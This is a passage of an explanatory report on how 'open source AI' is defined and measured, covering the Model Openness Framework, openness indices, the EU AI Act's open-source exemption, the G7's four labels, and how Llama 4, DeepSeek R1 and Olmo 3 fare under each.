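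In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) take a more systematic approach. They work out what different kinds of research require and ask whether a closed model, available only through the developer's service, or an open-weight model would be enough.

| Aim of the research | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
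| Show that an AI system can do a task at all | Enough | Enough |
| Measure how a model behaves | Only if researchers can rely on a fixed version | Enough |
| Compare models | Only if they can also separate the model from the software around it | Enough |
| Explain behaviour from a model's internal workings | Not enough | Sometimes enough |

Weights alone provide a good deal of the freedom to study, so Johnston's comparison with freeware understates their value. A downloaded copy stays the same, and researchers can inspect its internal states and the probability it assigns to every possible next token. Closed models can change without notice. The performance of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on a test of recognising prime numbers varied by up to 60% between their March and June 2023 versions. Developers of closed models also add hidden instructions and filters, so an outsider can't tell whether a response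 comes from the model itself or from these additions.

Researchers may need the data and checkpoints to study how training shaped a model, as in the Olmo experiment that the OSI cites. To show that a model learned a fact at a certain moment and later forgot it, they have to know that the fact was new to the model. They could insert facts into DeepSeek R1 by fine-tuning it, but they couldn't check whether its training data already contained them, and they would be studying fine-tuning instead of the original training.

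Organisations that build fully open models provide the material for this kind of work. Michaelov and colleagues name EleutherAI's Pythia and Ai2's OLMo among the most open models because both come with data, training code and checkpoints. An Ai2 team member said in a 2024 video that every part of the pipeline had to be open for a model to be "truly open".

Not all of these builders side with critics of the Open Source Initiative (OSI), though. When the OSI released its definition, Stella Biderman, EleutherAI's executive director, called it "a necessary step". EleutherAI, Ai2 and LLM360 had all built models that passed the OSI's trial run, and they would have lost little under a stricter rule.

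The best evidence against the critics is the work people have done without the data. *What is Open Source AI*, a set of slides from Maffulli's time at the OSI, includes the complaint that the OSI's definition is too strict, because developers have made thousands of Llama derivatives with new capabilities without needing Meta's training code. That count includes only the changes people can make with the weights. Nobody knows how many people would have removed part of the data and retrained the model if Meta had published the data, although the cost of retraining suggests few would have.

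In *Open AI in the Wild*, Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026) studied people who make and use such derivatives. They collected 52,518 posts and 731,615 comments, dated March 2023 to January 2025, from r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run models on their own machines. They used software to sort the posts by topic, then closely read about 130 of the most discussed threads.

The forum's members disagreed about what "open source" means. Some wanted the weights, data and training code, so that others could reproduce a model. Others thought open inference code was enough. They compared weights to the icons and images a program uses, which software licences have never required developers to publish in full. A more pragmatic group cared mainly about what they could do with a release. One of them called the source of a language model "economically useless", because hardly anyone can afford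 to retrain one. Another thought Meta's releases upheld the "spirit" of open source.

The study doesn't report how many members held each view, and a forum named after Llama is likely to attract people who are content with weights. But its members also valued training data and methods when they could afford to use them. When one member published a fine-tuned model called WizardVicunaLM along with the training method, others donated computing power to train larger versions. Members also thanked someone who shared a curated dataset for teaching models to reason.

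The pragmatists' argument about cost applies to retraining a model, but much less to examining its data. Anyone can search Olmo's training data for questions from a well-known test without training a model. Someone who finds them can warn everyone who relies on Olmo's score on that test, just as a programmer who finds a flaw in open source code helps users who will never read it.

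## Grades of openness in research, law and government documents

Someone who fine-tunes a model needs its weights, while someone who checks it for leaked test questions needs its training data. Many researchers therefore treat openness as a matter of degree and think a yes-or-no label leaves out too much information. They don't agree on what to measure. Paris and colleagues identified 98 distinct concepts of openness across different fields, according to the literature review in *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026).

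### The Model Openness Framework

*The Model Openness Framework* (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes completeness, which is how many components a developer releases, from openness, which is whether the licence on each component lets everyone use, study, change and share it. By these definitions, Llama falls short on openness because of its licence, while DeepSeek R1 falls short on completeness because it is missing data and code.

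Matt White works for the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports many open source projects. The foundation's AI group, LF AI & Data, turned the paper into a standard, *The Model Openness Framework (MOF) Specification* (2024), which sorts 17 components into three classes. To reach a class, a developer must release the components in that class and in every class below it.

| Class | Components it adds |
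|---|---|
| III, Open Model | Architecture, final weights, technical report, evaluation results, model card, data card, sample outputs (optional) |
| II, Open Tooling | Training code, inference code, evaluation code, evaluation data, supporting libraries and tools |
| I, Open Science | Research paper, datasets, code that prepared the data, checkpoints from during training, metadata (optional) |

A model card summarises a model's performance and intended uses, and a data card describes a dataset and how it was collected. Class III therefore requires more than the Open Weight Definition, which covers only the weights, but a developer can meet Class III without publishing training data or training code.

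The hospital in the OSI's example would probably stop at Class II, because Class I requires the datasets themselves. LF AI & Data also wants developers to document any privacy limits on sharing, but doesn't make clear whether doing so excuses them from sharing the data. Class I lets developers provide the datasets under any licence or none, which suits text from the web and comes close to Johnston's view that people need access to the data but not an open licence.

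White and colleagues require an open licence for all other components. They write that software is either open source or it isn't, and warn readers not to mistake their classes for a gradient of openness. BLOOM's developers documented it thoroughly, but it gets no class because its licence forbids certain uses. Many other models fail because they have no licence at all. White and colleagues cite a count in which this was true of about 65% of the models on Hugging Face.

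White and colleagues also have doubts about permissive software licences like R1's. Weights are data, and most such licences don't mention data, so they worry that a developer might demand royalties once a model has become popular. Nobody has tested this in court. White and colleagues still accept these licences, but they recommend ones written for data.

Developers classify their own models with an online tool, and other people can dispute the classification. As with the OSAID, no independent body checks it beforehand.

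### Scoring models

Liesenfeld and Dingemanse (2024), in *Rethinking open source generative AI*, went further and graded 40 text generators and 6 image generators on 14 features, including the training data, code, documentation and licence. All 46 were models that their developers described as open. A model got one point for each open feature, half a point for each partly open feature and nothing for each closed one. The researchers published the evidence for every judgment so that others could challenge it.

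OLMo, BloomZ (a version of BLOOM tuned to follow instructions) and LLM360's AmberChat ranked highest among the text generators. For roughly the bottom third, developers had released the weights and little else, and some of these models were barely more open than ChatGPT, which the researchers had included as a closed reference. Models from Meta, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and Cohere all appeared in the lower ranks. Meta had described Llama 2's original training data only as "a new mix of data from publicly available sources", and it withheld the million or more human comparisons it had used for fine-tuning.

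Liesenfeld and Dingemanse call this open-washing. They also describe "release by blogpost", in which companies announce models with a table of favourable test scores and no peer-reviewed paper. Among the image generators, only Stable Diffusion stood out as open. Other researchers had found pornography and harmful stereotypes by auditing its training images, which they couldn't have done with the weights alone.

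The same researchers have since started a larger index, the European Open Source AI Index. Dingemanse and Liesenfeld (2025) introduced it with 15 features, and by August 2026 it covered more than 120 systems. YuLan-Mini from China and Apertus from Switzerland head the list, followed by BLOOMZ and Olmo 3. DeepSeek R1 is around the middle, and all the Llama models are below it. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models, built a separate index and got a similar result at the top. OLMo scored highest with 89 points, Nvidia's Nemotron Nano scored 67, and no model got full marks. Artificial Analysis doesn't treat a higher score as always better, since a developer may have good reasons to keep some data private.

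Adding up points is a problem because a strength in one area can make up for a failure in another. BLOOMZ ranks third in the European index although the licence on its weights restricts use, and White and colleagues won't classify BLOOM at all for the same reason. Whisper, which failed both the OSI's test and Johnston's, ranks about twentieth. The total also depends on how much each feature counts. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse weighted all 14 equally in 2024, so a peer-reviewed paper counted as much as the original training data. They said other weightings might suit other purposes, and predicted that companies would lobby for the easiest features to count most.

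Mozilla's Columbia Convening avoided this problem by not calculating a total. In February 2024, Mozilla and Columbia University's Institute of Global Politics brought together more than 40 researchers and practitioners. Mozilla's *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* describes how each part of an AI system contributes to its openness. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025) summarises the proposal as covering the infrastructure and the finished product as well as the model. The framework is useful to someone deciding what to release, but it doesn't define which systems to call open source.

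### Whether open source needs a threshold

Opponents of grades argue that "open source" has always been a yes-or-no label, and that it is useful because it saves users from studying each licence. If openness were graded, Meta could call Llama somewhat open and keep most of the benefit of the "open source" name.

Liesenfeld and Dingemanse think a threshold is the greater danger. In a reply to juliaferraioli's thread *Open Source AI needs to require data to be viable* on the OSI's forum, they wrote that a single definition gives corporate lobbyists "a single pressure point". They compared this to fair trade coffee, which began as a way to get farmers better terms and became a marketing tool for Starbucks and Nestlé after those companies helped weaken the standards.

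The objection seems right about licences but much weaker about components. A company that exceeds a licence's user limit can't use the model without permission, however well the developer documented it. But people can still do many things with a model whose dataset is missing. White and colleagues combine a threshold for the licence with grades for the components, which fits this difference better than a single label or a single score.

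Grades don't settle who may call a model "open source", however. That requires a threshold on the scale, and the OSI and its critics would choose different ones. Legislators also had to choose a threshold.

### The AI Act

The European Union's AI Act exempts developers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, from some duties if they release the models as open source. Developers must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and how to use it. The licence must let people access, use, modify and distribute the model. Developers do not have to release the training data or training code to qualify.

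Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, such a licence may require credit and may require people to share modified versions under the same terms. It may not limit a model to research or non-commercial use, forbid redistribution, or require companies with more than a certain number of users to get a separate licence. Llama's 700 million-user threshold matches that last restriction almost exactly, and Meta's revenue limit for Muse Spark Open would probably be disallowed for the same reason. The developer also can't charge for the model or offer it only on a website that makes money from advertisements, but may sell optional support.

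The Commission accepts licence terms that forbid uses posing a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, as long as the terms are proportionate and don't single out particular users. Point 6 of the OSI's Open Source Definition makes no such exception, so a model could be open source in EU law with a licence that the OSI would reject.

A developer who meets the conditions doesn't have to:

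- prepare technical documentation for the authorities
- prepare information for companies that build on the model
- appoint a representative in the EU, if it is based elsewhere

Under the EU AI Act, a provider that releases a general-purpose model under an open-source licence must still have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content used for training. The Commission explains that the Act keeps these duties because a release under an open licence may reveal little about the data. Critics of the OSI make the same point, but they would not call such a release open source. The EU accepts the term and requires the summary from all providers of general-purpose models.

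The exemption doesn't apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. For smaller models, the exemption has mattered more since 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Liesenfeld and Dingemanse warned about this exemption when the Act was still a draft. They expected companies to put an open licence on the weights, which reveal the least about how a model works, and use it to avoid explaining the rest. The final conditions allow that. The licences of DeepSeek R1 and Olmo 3 both meet them, so the Act offers no extra relief to a developer who also publishes the data and training code.

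The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act on 27 July 2026, apparently without changing the exemption. *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick, lists the main changes as later deadlines for high-risk systems, new prohibitions, wider permission to process personal data when checking for bias, and a larger enforcement role for the EU's AI Office. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the amendment, reports that it rolled back nothing already in force, which would include the duties that had applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. One change slightly affects developers of these models, because the Commission can no longer make a voluntary code of practice generally valid through its own legal act.

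### The G7's four labels

On 29 May 2026, the digital and technology ministers of the G7 (2026), a group of seven large advanced economies, approved a shared vocabulary for open AI in Paris. They wrote that openness "is not binary" and asked people to state which components a developer has released instead of just calling a model open. Their text has four labels, all for AI released free of charge:

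| Label | Components | Licence |
|---|---|---|
| Open Source AI with Open Data | Weights, deployment code, training code and all training data | Open source |
| Open Source AI | Weights, deployment code, training code and training data, with exceptions | Open source |
| Open Weights AI | Weights and deployment code | Open source |
| Weights Available AI | Weights and deployment code | Restricts use, for example by purpose or region |

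Deployment code is another name for inference code. The exceptions for Open Source AI apply only where sharing the data is "legally or technically impossible", and the developer must then provide data information about whatever is missing.

The G7's wording is stricter than the text of the OSAID, which doesn't require the release of any dataset. A company that could lawfully publish its data but withholds them to keep them from competitors gets only the Open Weights label. The hospital can still call its model Open Source AI if privacy law prevents it from sharing its records. The ministers didn't say which jurisdiction's law counts, so their wording also leaves unanswered the OSI's question of whether Pythia would be open source only in Japan.

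The Open Source Initiative spent three months helping to draft the text and took part in the negotiations. It acknowledges that the ministers allow fewer reasons for withholding data than its own definition (the OSAID). It also notes that the OSAID is stricter in another respect, because it requires information about the data for every model, while the G7 requires it only when the data themselves are missing.

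The G7 text is a "non-binding reference" and does not change existing laws. France, Germany and Italy belong to both the G7 and the EU. Their ministers have therefore endorsed a vocabulary that classes R1 as Open Weights AI, while the law in their countries can treat it as open source.

### Three models under five sets of rules

No authority has assigned the labels in this table. They follow from applying each text to the three releases.

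| | Llama 4 | DeepSeek R1 | Olmo 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSAID | Not open source | Not open source | Open source |
| Open Weight Definition (draft) | Fails | Open weight | Open weight |
| Model Openness Framework | No class | Class III at most | Class I, if the documentation is complete |
| G7 typology | Weights Available AI | Open Weights AI | Open Source AI with Open Data |
| AI Act's licence condition | Fails | Meets it | Meets it |

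Two entries are uncertain. R1 reaches Class III only if the description of the training data in DeepSeek's paper is detailed enough to serve as a data card. Olmo 3 gets the G7's highest label only if Ai2's open licence on the corpus is sufficient. Otherwise its label would be Open Source AI, one step lower.

Llama 4 fails every test in the table, including the one for open weights. Yet the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists it as an open-weight model. Michaelov and colleagues define a model as open-weight if a researcher can download the weights, the tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), a full account of the architecture and enough code to run it. Their definition places no conditions on the licence.

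That makes sense for their purpose, because a licence doesn't change what researchers can learn from experiments on the weights. But a business that reads "open-weight" in a research paper and assumes it may use the model freely could be badly mistaken. Calling Llama "Weights Available" avoids implying that permission, although the term hasn't yet replaced "open-weight" in ordinary use.

### How many models earn each label

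Within days of the G7 publishing its labels, RedMonk, a software industry analyst firm, applied them to a sample of leading models in *The G7 on Open Source vs Open Weights*. After excluding 28 closed models, it classed half of the 40 downloadable models as Open Weights AI and half as Weights Available AI. None qualified as Open Source AI, with or without open data.

A few models came close. IBM publishes detailed documentation of its training but not the code, and DeepSeek has released some of its training code but not the full pipeline. RedMonk left out Olmo and Pythia because it didn't consider them competitive with the other models. Its finding that no model reached the upper two categories therefore applies to the models that companies are most likely to choose between. If it had included Olmo, at least one model would have reached those categories.

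RedMonk concludes that the G7 has in effect replaced the term "open source AI" with "open weights", at least until fully open models become more competitive. It welcomes the change because developers could then advertise their openness without weakening what "open source" means for software. Supporters of a looser definition argued that nobody would use a very strict one, but RedMonk suspects that this would not be a bad thing.
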